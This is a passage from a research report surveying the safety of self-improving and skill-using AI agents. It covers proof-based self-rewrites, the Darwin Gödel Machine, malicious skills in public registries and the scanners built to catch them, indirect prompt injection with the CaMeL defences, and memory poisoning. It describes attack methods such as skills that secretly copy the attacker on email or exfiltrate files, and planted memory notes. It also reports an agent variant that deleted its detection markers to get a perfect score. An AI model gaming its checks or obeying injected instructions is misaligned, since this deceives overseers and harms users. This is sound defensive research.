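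Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents T from giving that assurance about itself. Under the theorem, T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By the theorem, it could then prove the false claim that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable, and a machine using T can't in this way approve a successor that relies on T as much as it does.

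One partial answer is for each machine to use a stronger system than its successor. T₁₀ can include an axiom that T₉ is reliable, T₉ can include one that T₈ is reliable, and so on. A machine that starts with T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉, but the chain ends after ten generations, and each machine can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss ways to keep the chain going, but these also have drawbacks. Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability, which lets a system hold almost fully accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. These are mathematical results rather than working designs.

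Some self-rewrites avoid the obstacle. A machine that replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one can prove directly that both give the same output, without establishing whether its successor's future proofs are reliable. The obstacle matters when the successor will make new kinds of decisions, as a system that keeps learning will.

### From proof to test

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the idea of a system that rewrites its own code but gave up the proofs. They argue that most changes to an AI system can't be proved in practice to help. For example, a new tool for running tests seems useful for a coding agent, but it may confuse an agent working with a different setup. Their system makes the change and measures the result.

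The system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and code that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model's weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that have scored well and produced few offspring. The agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

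An agent can therefore enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a change that doesn't help at first may make a later improvement possible. A Gödel machine would make such a change only if it could first prove that the change was worthwhile.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The successful changes included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own solutions. The system outperformed both a version in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest agent. The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks, which suggests that the agents had not merely adapted to the test.

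Choosing the best of many agents can still exaggerate progress. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 20% of all tasks, and each takes a test of ten tasks. Two or three will probably solve at least five by luck. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with ten tasks and testing the more promising agents on additional tasks.

Zhang and colleagues accepted tests instead of proofs, which allowed their system to improve through changes whose value nobody could have proved. The tests guarantee nothing about situations they didn't cover, whereas a proof that a program never writes outside its buffer holds for every input. Zhang and colleagues also have to assume that better scores reflect better programming, and that better programmers are better at improving themselves.

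A separate experiment showed how that assumption can fail. Researchers asked the system to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims using markers that the agent's code added to its records. One variant removed the markers and got a perfect score, because the scoring program found no false claims even though the agent was still making them.

The researchers ran all their experiments in a sandbox with human oversight, but a sandbox could not have prevented this, because the agent was supposed to edit its own code. The trick would have been much harder if the sandbox had kept a separate record of tool use that the agent couldn't change.

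## Public registries of skills for AI agents

The self-rewriting agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine made their own tools, but most people who want an agent to do something new install a skill that a stranger wrote. They often find it in a public registry, a website that lists thousands of skills.

A skill is a folder of files. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for reviewing code. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name, a short description and the phrases that should activate the skill, such as "review code". It then gives instructions to read all the source files, run a script on each one, and report any security problems. The folder also holds the script and some reference data. An agent first loads only the descriptions of its skills, so it can keep a large collection without filling its working context. It reads a skill's full instructions when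 a task calls for them and runs the script as instructed.

To install a skill, the user copies its folder to where the agent looks for skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives the skill no privileges that the agent lacked. But the skill can direct an agent that already has access to the user's files, command line, network connection and login credentials. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two registries in July and August 2026. Half contained evidence that the skill could run commands, 31% that it could send data over the network, and 13% that it could reach credentials. Most of these skills are probably legitimate, since a skill that installs software, for example, has to run commands.

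Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. It also released the format as an open standard, and OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI support skills too. According to Pandey and colleagues, one crawl of the registry skillsmp.com found 15,082 skills in December 2025, and another found 73,193 a month later. By March 2026, a study of three platforms and GitHub had counted 238,180 different skills. Some of this growth may come from registries finding skills that already existed, because skillsmp.com and another large registry, skills.rest, collect them automatically from public projects. Neither registry reviewed the skills for security. Anthropic's documentation advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly.

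Attackers soon exploited public skill registries, including ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw, which people use to run personal agents. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that researchers found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub in February 2026, about 20% of all listings. Some belonged to a campaign called ClawHavoc, which spread password-stealing programs disguised as productivity skills.

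The report is a LinkedIn post, so the exact count is uncertain. If 1,184 skills were a fifth of the registry, ClawHub had about 5,900 in all. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) collected 13,600 skills from ClawHub through March for *AgentTrap*, and 1,184 would be about 9% of those. They also found malicious or unsafe skills there, including some with many downloads, so popularity was not a reliable sign of safety.

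### From 98,380 skills to 157

Legitimate skills also read passwords and contact servers, so suspicious code does not prove that a skill is malicious. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the most suspicious skills to see what the code did. They began with 98,380 skills collected from skillsmp.com and skills.rest in January 2026.

The first stage searched for 14 suspicious patterns. Software looked for signs such as code that downloads and runs another program, and a language model checked the instructions for hidden orders or attempts to override the user. This stage flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. The researchers classed the other 94,093 as probably harmless and never ran them.

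The researchers then ran each flagged skill in a sandbox three to five times, with different inputs and a 60-second limit. The sandbox contained fake keys, and it recorded network traffic and file changes. In 762 skills, the researchers saw at least one warning sign, such as the skill sending a fake key to an outside server. Two of the researchers separately examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers.

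One of the 157 skills was a calculator whose script gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Another was an almost exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that told the agent to run a script that uploaded the user's files. An email skill told the agent to blind-copy the attacker on messages and not to mention it. Instructions like these are common. Of the harmful elements the researchers identified, 84% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in program files.

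One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, impersonating a different brand with each, so the total depends heavily on what this one attacker did that winter.

The count of confirmed malicious skills is also a minimum. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the 4,130 skills that had been flagged but not confirmed as malicious. About 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the short runs, and the researchers do not say how many of these would have done harm. Another 1.9%, or about eight skills, were attacks that needed several sessions. If the sample was typical, the runs missed roughly 80 attacks of that kind alone. The study did not include a comparable check of the 94,093 skills that passed the pattern search.

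In the earlier study, from January 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a much higher figure. They scanned 31,132 skills and labeled 26.1% of them "vulnerable". But they did not run the skills, and their label covers malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous if misused. They say their method can't reliably separate the three. A skill could be labeled vulnerable for not specifying which version of another program it needed. The highest rate, 67.4%, was among tools for security testing, many of which have to do suspicious things to work.

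The scanner's mistakes do not explain the difference between the two studies. On skills that people had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its alarms were correct and its recall was 82.5%. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills would be

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27%,

almost the same as the reported one. The studies differ because they counted different things, as the table shows.

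| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Signs that the skill can run commands | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 | Any risky pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 31,132 | A pattern that strongly suggests malice | 5.2% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | An automated verdict that the skill is a threat | About 5% |
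| Liu and colleagues, February | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour that two people confirmed after a run | 0.16% |

The highest figures matter for deciding how tightly to confine skills, because an attacker can exploit a legitimate skill that has broad access. The best-supported estimate of the share of skills built to do harm is 0.16%, although it is certainly too low.

Reading a sample of skills can't easily improve on that estimate. Pandey and colleagues read 140 listings that their automated scan had judged harmless and found no threats, but up to 2.1% of such listings could still be threats, about 13 times the February figure. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.16%, they would have needed to read nearly 1,900 listings without finding a threat.

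### What a scanner would leave behind

Having two researchers examine each skill takes too long for users who want one right away, so several groups have built automatic scanners. SkillGate, built by Yang and colleagues, first searches a skill for 530 patterns and passes it if none match. If any match, SkillGate sends the matching passages and some surrounding text to a language model, which decides whether the skill passes.

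The researchers tested it on 1,500 real skills presumed harmless and 150 malicious ones made for the test. The patterns alone caught 90% of the malicious skills but also flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model cut the false alarm rate to 1.13%, but the model also cleared about 20 malicious skills that the patterns had caught.

On the same test, ClawVet had higher recall than SkillGate but flagged half of the harmless skills, while Cisco's Skill Scanner did worse than SkillGate on both measures. The next table applies the three scanners' error rates to the February collection, which had 157 malicious skills among 98,380. It is only an illustration, because the rates come from a different set of skills.

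| Scanner | Recall | False alarm rate | Malicious skills passed | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 157 | 0 | 0.160% |
| SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.13% | 36 | 1,110 | 0.037% |
| ClawVet | 89.3% | 50.4% | 17 | 49,504 | 0.034% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 47.3% | 17.4% | 83 | 17,091 | 0.102% |

SkillGate would flag 121 malicious skills and 1,110 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false, because harmless skills are so much more common. The scanner can still be useful. Suppose a malicious skill does 999 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The admission rule from the first section then sets a limit of 0.1% on the chance that an accepted skill is malicious. A user who can't tell the skills apart should refuse them all without a scanner, but can accept those that pass SkillGate, since only about 0.04%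 of them are malicious.

ClawVet leaves a slightly cleaner collection but rejects half the registry. If each harmless skill is worth one unit, the net gain is about 61,000 units with SkillGate and 32,000 with ClawVet. The skills that pass Cisco's scanner just miss the limit, so the user should refuse those as well.

The case for SkillGate depends on how many skills are malicious. The malicious share of the skills it passes stays within the limit as long as the whole collection contains fewer than about 420 malicious skills. The 80 or so attacks that the short runs probably missed would not change the decision, but it could change if even a tenth of the untriggered skills were malicious. If a fifth of ClawHub's listings were malicious, about 5.5% of the skills SkillGate passed would also be malicious, which is far above the limit.

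The benefit matters just as much. The instruction files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested barely changed how often agents succeeded. If a skill gives only a tenth of the benefit assumed here, the limit falls to 0.01%, and even the skills that SkillGate passes are too risky. A user who knows that a skill solves a problem they have can accept more risk than someone who collects skills in case they prove useful.

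Scanners' error rates vary a lot between tests. Cisco's scanner caught 47% of the malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), it caught 91% but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills. In *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the default version of Cisco's scanner caught 79% in one mixed collection and 45% in another. The studies used different settings, and probably different versions, but the contents of each collection clearly matter too. A single pair of error rates is therefore weak evidence of how a scanner will do on a new registry.

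Ordinary antivirus software did worst. Zhuang and colleagues uploaded 91 malicious skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, and it flagged none of them. The researchers think this is because antivirus engines look for known files, addresses and sequences of code, while many of these attacks are ordinary-looking instructions to an agent. A language model that checked the skills' files for unsafe behaviour flagged 80 of the 91, along with 2 of 50 harmless skills. But the researchers wrote the model's instructions and also built 81 of the 91 malicious skills, so the model may do less well on other people's attacks. Attackers can also rewrite a malicious skill so that a scanner no longer recognises it.

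### Running a skill before trusting it

Reading a skill can show that it contains a suspicious command, but not whether the command will run or whether the skill's stated purpose requires it. Li and colleagues designed SkillSentry to answer both questions with a controlled experiment.

SkillSentry first infers from a skill's description what the skill needs to do. It then checks the skill's files for anything that might do more than that and plans a test for each suspicion. Each test uses two versions of a simulated environment, one of which has an added decoy that the task does not require, such as a fake password file. An agent performs the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment.

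SkillSentry ignores actions that the agent also takes in the runs without the skill. It compares the two environments to see whether the decoy triggered any action. It reports a violation only if the skill caused a completed action that the skill's stated purpose doesn't justify.

According to its own text, a skill called oura-briefing deleted temporary files only after the user had confirmed. A scanner that only read the skill treated this claim as true. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task with and without the skill, confirming nothing either time. The files disappeared only when the skill was used.

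In the two mixed collections, SkillSentry caught 96% and 95% of the harmful skills, with false alarm rates of 4.2% and 2.3%. It caught only 8% and 4% when the researchers ran skills on general tasks without using the code to plan the tests. When they left out the runs without the skill, the average false alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 10%, because the system attributed the agent's own behavior to the skills.

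SkillSentry is slow. It needed between 52 and 119 seconds per skill, depending on the collection. At the slower rate, testing 98,380 skills one after another would take about 136 days, while SkillGate could scan them in less than a day. A registry could run SkillSentry only on skills that a fast scanner had flagged, but it would then miss whatever the scanner had missed.

Truong-Le and colleagues also combined reading a skill with running it, and measured what each contributed. Their sandbox agent had up to 300 seconds to try out a skill and was told to skip and record any dangerous step. A language model then judged the skill from different combinations of evidence.

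| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and suspicious patterns | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. Adding only the list of suspicious patterns made the model flag too few skills, and it missed nearly two thirds of the malicious ones. The full system caught somewhat fewer malicious skills than Cisco's default scanner, which found 73, but it wrongly flagged 5 of the 60 harmless skills, while Cisco's flagged 33. It also used much larger models than a simple scanner does. Its false alarm rate is still high for a registry, since at that rate it would flag about 8,000 of the harmless skills in the February collection.

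A sandbox run is much better at showing that a skill is malicious than that it is harmless. If a skill sends a fake password to a stranger's server, the run has revealed malicious behaviour. If nothing happens, the skill may be harmless, or the run may not have met the condition that triggers it. Two skills in the February study stayed dormant until they received a particular codeword. Even a skill that misbehaves at random in one session out of 100 has a 95% chance of getting through five test runs unnoticed. Truong-Le and colleagues say that a run without malicious actions does not show that a skill is benign. SkillSentry labels a skill "unresolved" if it can't reach the suspicious behaviour, which is more accurate than calling it safe but leaves the user to decide.

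The result also depends on which agent runs the skill. Zhuang and colleagues gave their 91 malicious skills to GPT-5.4-mini in two settings. With a simple set of tools, the model carried out 43 of the attacks. In Codex CLI, a full coding agent, it carried out 64, partly because it got further into the work and reached more of the harmful steps. A registry that tested with the simpler setup would have missed some skills that could harm Codex users.

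### After the skill is approved

All of these checks apply to the skill as it was when tested. Its author can change it later, and so can an attacker who takes over the author's account.

One protection is version pinning, in which the user approves one exact version and the agent refuses to load any other. Software calculates a short fingerprint of the approved files and checks that it still matches. Pinning also makes updates easier to review, because the user can read only what has changed since the approved version. The malicious copy of the presentation skill differed from the original by three lines out of 487, and a comparison would make these changes obvious when they could easily be missed in the whole file.

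But pinning the folder is not enough if the skill downloads other programs when it runs, as 118 of the 157 malicious skills did. The skill's developer could replace the downloaded program at any time without touching the approved files. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this danger with a skill that claimed to create GIF images. Once the user had approved it, it could download and run ransomware without asking again. Pinning therefore has to cover every program the skill downloads, or the agent has to block such downloads. A pinned skill also keeps its old faults until someone approves a newer version.

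Users can also wait to install a version until it has been public for, say, two weeks, in the hope that someone else will find any problem first. This would have done little good on skillsmp.com and skills.rest in their first three months, when the malicious skills stayed up until Liu and colleagues reported them. The registries then removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days. Like the copiers in Rogers's model, people who wait benefit only if somebody else has done the checking, so a waiting period is most useful on a registry where researchers or scanners regularly examine new skills. Because waiting delays urgent repairs, a user may want to make an exception for them.

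Neither measure limits what an approved skill can do, as a permission list would. SKILL.md has a field that resembles a permission list, where the author can name the tools the skill uses. But Pandey and colleagues explain that in at least one major agent, naming a tool there lets the agent use it without asking for confirmation, and all other tools remain available.

Authors don't fill in the field reliably either. Of 6,061 listings that Pandey and colleagues could check, only 770 named any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Authors on ClawHub used the field about twice as often as those on skillsmp.com, but 88% of their lists were incomplete, compared with 31% on skillsmp.com. On phones and in web browsers, researchers have usually found instead that developers ask for more access than they need. Those systems block anything the developer didn't request, so leaving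 something out breaks the program, whereas a skill works just as well with an incomplete list.

At least four proposals would add fields to the standard for things like credentials and required permissions. More detailed lists would help people review skills, but they would restrict nothing unless the agent's software enforced them, as the memory limits in the previous section were enforced on outside code. Enforcement would have stopped the malicious calculator, because its script needed a network connection to reach the attacker and arithmetic doesn't require one. The email skill would be harder to stop, because it legitimately needed permission to send email, and that permission was enough to copy the user's messages to the attacker.

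## Assistants that read and remember untrusted text

The email skill at the end of the last section did harm because its author was dishonest. An assistant with no bad skills can do the same harm after reading one dishonest email. Somebody hides an instruction in a message, web page or shared document, and the assistant comes across it during an ordinary job and acts on it as if the user had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. (In the direct kind, the instruction comes in the user's own message.)

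The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens, and works out its response from all of it. Willison, who named prompt injection, compares it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison wrote in 2025 that nobody knew a reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in trusted text while using untrusted text only as information.

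Developers can mark the untrusted text or remind the model of the user's request, but the model may still follow an attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested these measures with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time with no defence, 42% when the untrusted text was marked, and 28% when the software repeated the user's request.

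### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind, puts the boundary outside the model. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the assistant between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the sales report to Dana, whose address is in the notes of yesterday's meeting. The first model, the planner, sees the request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

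```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Dana's email address?", notes)
report  = read_file("sales report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the notes to another model, called the reader, which has no tools and can only return an answer.

Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to email the company's passwords to a stranger. The planner can't follow this instruction because it never receives that line. The line may change what the reader returns, but the reader can't open the password file or send anything. Its output goes into the variable called "address", and the program continues as written.

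The reader could still return the stranger's address instead of Dana's, so the interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Here, it records that the address came from notes several people can edit and that the report is private. Before sending the email, it checks a policy, such as one that lets a private file go only to people who already have permission to read it. The stranger doesn't have permission, so the interpreter doesn't send the email. Computer scientists call this record-keeping information-flow tracking.

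In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated how much protection comes from separating the planner from untrusted text and how much comes from the policy. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests, 97 need an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary. The separation is generally enough to stop these. In the other 47, the program already contains the kind of action the attacker needs, so the policy has to stop the attack.

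### What the protection costs

CaMeL stops AgentDojo's attacks very well but completes fewer of the ordinary tasks. The first row of the table gives CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote beside their own measurement of an undefended assistant. The second row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's released code to compare CaMeL with a rival design. The third comes from a rerun by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2.

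| Test | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83.0% with no defence | 0% |
| All of AgentDojo, adapted code | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's policies off | 0 of 231 |

CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant. The completion rates vary so much because they come from different models, settings and tasks, and the first rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The banking result gives the best evidence of the cause, since turning on the policies nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

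Newer models lose less performance when they have to plan without seeing the untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks divided among several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Some tasks remain difficult however good the planner is, because the steps are in the untrusted text. If a user asks the assistant to read a letter from the landlord and do what it requires, the planner can't know whether to make a payment, change a standing order or write a reply. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the assistant must follow the instructions in a file precisely. In Garby and colleagues' runs with the policies off, CaMeL's planner sometimes solved this by writing a program that could carry out any instruction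 the reader found. This completed the task but again let whoever wrote the file control the assistant, and two attacks succeeded that way.

The same restriction limits what an assistant can learn from outside material. A planner that can't read a project's AGENTS.md file can't follow its useful advice about testing either, unless the user declares the file trusted. To decide whether to trust it, the user faces the vetting problem described in the first section.

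Programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen face a harder version of this problem, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each possible situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Their system kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on a test of computer use.

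When a policy blocks something the user wants, the assistant can ask for approval. Garby and colleagues describe another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers found that many of the tasks needed information flows that no secure policy would allow, and they suggested asking the user to confirm those flows. In the example above, the assistant would have to ask even if the address really was Dana's, unless she already had access to the report. A user who has approved twenty harmless emails may not look closely at the next one. AgentDojo runs automatically, so it can't measure how carefully people would answer.

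### What still gets through

A dishonest author can also deceive the user without changing the assistant's actions. If someone changes the notes to say that the client has accepted a higher price, the reader will include this in its summary and the assistant will pass it on. CaMeL can record that the claim came from the notes, but it cannot determine whether the claim is true.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a borderline case with TACIT, a related system. A user asked the assistant to book a hotel whose reviews included an attacker's recommendation for a different hotel. The assistant booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. The paper argues that the scoring is at fault, since the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. This is a fair defence of TACIT,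 but a planted review can still influence where the user stays next time.

False information can also change which part of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The assistant's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement without being given any new instruction. Comparing the page's code with a screenshot, or asking a second model, may catch some of these tricks, but the researchers also designed attacks to get around both checks.

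The tracking can have gaps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an assistant that has no tracking and answers an email. A hidden instruction makes the reader quote the user's private notes in its reply, which the assistant then sends. If the interpreter labels the notes and anything derived from them as private, it can block the reply.

A program can still reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. If the balance is high, the variable stays public, and the program can send an email that depends on it. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs outside the part of the system that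 tracks information, so an attacker could extract a secret a little at a time from whether each attempt was blocked.

### Later designs

Garby and colleagues built an assistant in which a computer-checked proof rules out such gaps in the tracking. The assistant first tries out its program in an artificial environment, so it can correct errors without exposing the planner to real untrusted text. The planner can also state in advance that a particular piece of untrusted information may be used for a particular action, such as paying the bill in a named file.

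With GPT-5.2, this assistant completed 75% of the banking tasks with its protections on, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the assistant to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Information-flow tracking can't distinguish a false bill from a real one, so it can stop this attack only by refusing all payments based on the file.

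Peters-Gill and colleagues studied several protected assistants working together. In their example, one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treat the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator includes a summary of it in its message to the third. The third agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner reads the hidden instruction as a request and adds the email to its program.

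The researchers fixed this with separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the data channel's contents never reach the receiving planner. On their version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with the two channels.

That average covers large differences between models. Without any protection, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make CaMeL unnecessary, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every attack on AgentDojo by having a language model remove suspicious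 text from whatever the tools returned, and their agent still completed 74% of ordinary tasks. They took this as a sign that the test was too easy. A perfect score on it is therefore weak evidence for any of these defences. A stronger argument for CaMeL is that its planner never receives the attacker's text.

Other designs relax that separation to get more work done. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets short hints from untrusted text reach the agent that uses the tools, after a detector has checked them. Its safety depends on attackers struggling to write a short instruction that passes the detector and still fools the model. That assumption is plausible today, though attackers can try repeatedly.

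### Notes planted in memory

An assistant with long-term memory can save what it reads and use it weeks later. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how untrusted text can become trusted when one agent passes it to another, and the same can happen between sessions. If the assistant saves a summary of a web page without recording where it came from, a later session may load it as a fact about the user.

Some companies are already trying to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant favourable notes in assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. These were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. Tools for adding such prompts to a website are freely available.

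The prompts were usually behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a good source. A planner like CaMeL's would give little protection here, because the text arrives as the user's own request.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its findings don't show how many notes were saved or how many recommendations changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours seen earlier no longer worked. It recommends that users check where such buttons lead and delete unfamiliar entries from the assistant's memory. Deleting entries helps only if the user can recognise a planted one, and a note that a certain website is reliable looks much like something the user might have asked for.

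### Permission to store and permission to influence

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues argue that permission to store an item should not include permission for it to influence later actions. An assistant can keep a document for reference without treating its contents as instructions. Whether the document may influence an action depends on what the assistant is about to do and for whom, so that has to be decided again each time the document comes up.

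They give the example of a note recording that a user prefers the fastest option even when it costs more. On a web page, the note is only a claim about the user. In the assistant's memory, it can affect the assistant's suggestions, and as a fixed rule in a purchasing routine, it can make the routine spend money. If the note is false, the same wording does more harm at each step. In the first section's admission rule, H therefore depends on what the note is allowed to do as well as where it is stored.

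*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a foreign trade assistant that has different rules for different kinds of stored material. After a session, a separate process reviews the conversation. It can update the user's profile and the assistant's long-term memory by itself, but it can only propose new or changed skills, which take effect after the user confirms them. The model's weights, the tools and the review process stay fixed.

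EvoAgent asks the user to confirm only changes to how the assistant works, which should mean fewer requests than asking about every note. But a planted recommendation would probably go into memory, which needs no confirmation. The published evaluation doesn't test these rules. On 172 trade tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with EvoAgent than when it received only the final question, but this was a single run that GPT-5.2 also graded, and two other models did worse with EvoAgent than without it.

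*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a stricter way to limit how stored memories influence an assistant. Its system records the origin of each memory when the assistant saves it, and later summarising or rewording can't give the memory more authority than its origin allows. The assistant can still use a memory from an untrusted source as information, but it can't, for example, send private data to an address from that memory unless something with the necessary authority has approved it.

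### Testing the gates on memory

Many defences against poisoned memories inspect an item before the assistant saves it, while others act when the assistant retrieves the item or is about to use it. Retrieval needs its own protection because, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, assistants normally pick the memories most similar to the current request without checking whether the source is trustworthy.

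The next table compares four defences, including the one based on origin. *MemPoison* (2026) tested a language model that judges each item before the assistant saves it. *SMSR* (2026) tested a filter for suspicious text and a gate that admits only items with a valid digital signature. The studies used different attacks and tasks, so the table does not rank the defences.

| Defence | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary performance, without and with it |
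|---|---|---|
| Language model judges each item | 55–67%, then 18% | 91–97%, then 94% |
| Filter for suspicious text | 93–100%, then 87–100% | 90%, then 90% |
| Valid signature required | 93–100%, then 0% | 90%, then 90% |
| Authority limited by origin | 38%, then 0% | 69%, then 69% |

The two defences that check where an item came from stopped every attack in these tests, with no measured drawback. The signature result applies only to attackers who can't get their items signed, because signed attacks passed the gate. As with programs, a signature identifies a memory's source but doesn't guarantee that its content is sound. For signed attacks, *SMSR* adds a second defence that gives the assistant a random selection of the retrieved memories, so that a few bad ones have less influence. This also leaves out useful memories, and ordinary performance fell from 90% to 85%.

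Requiring signatures would also exclude most of the outside material this report covers, because strangers' web pages and documents don't carry signatures the assistant trusts. The tests measured performance on ordinary questions, which may not depend on such material. Limiting authority by origin seems better suited to an assistant that should keep learning from strangers, because the assistant can save their information and restrict only which decisions may be based on it.

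Gates that judge the text do worst on plain falsehoods. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested one that caught 83% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless text, even when that text was full of suspicious words. The same gate accepted all 360 memories that contained false statements instead of instructions. A sentence such as "the meeting is on Friday" looks the same whether it is true or false, so checking it requires another source.

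A gate can also look secure because it saves nothing. In one run described in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a gate rejected all 23 items it considered. No poisoned item entered the memory, but the assistant also learned nothing from the run. *Utility Under Attack* recommends measuring how useful the memory remains, because the attack success rate is the same for a memory that resists poisoning and one that has become useless.

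### Forgetting a note and everything made from it

Deleting a planted note, like deleting the planted skills in the first section, may not end its influence. Traces can remain in summaries, search indexes and copies, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). The same problem arises when users ask an assistant to forget something private. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), researchers planted 35 secrets in conversations, and a small model that wrote summaries copied 14 word for word into new memories.

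*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording the provenance of every message, so that deleting one also deletes the messages derived from it. *Always-On Agents* describes a less drastic method, which first withdraws everything derived from the deleted item and then restores only what passes a new check. Both methods need a record of what each item was derived from, which an assistant may no longer have once it has merged many conversations into one summary.

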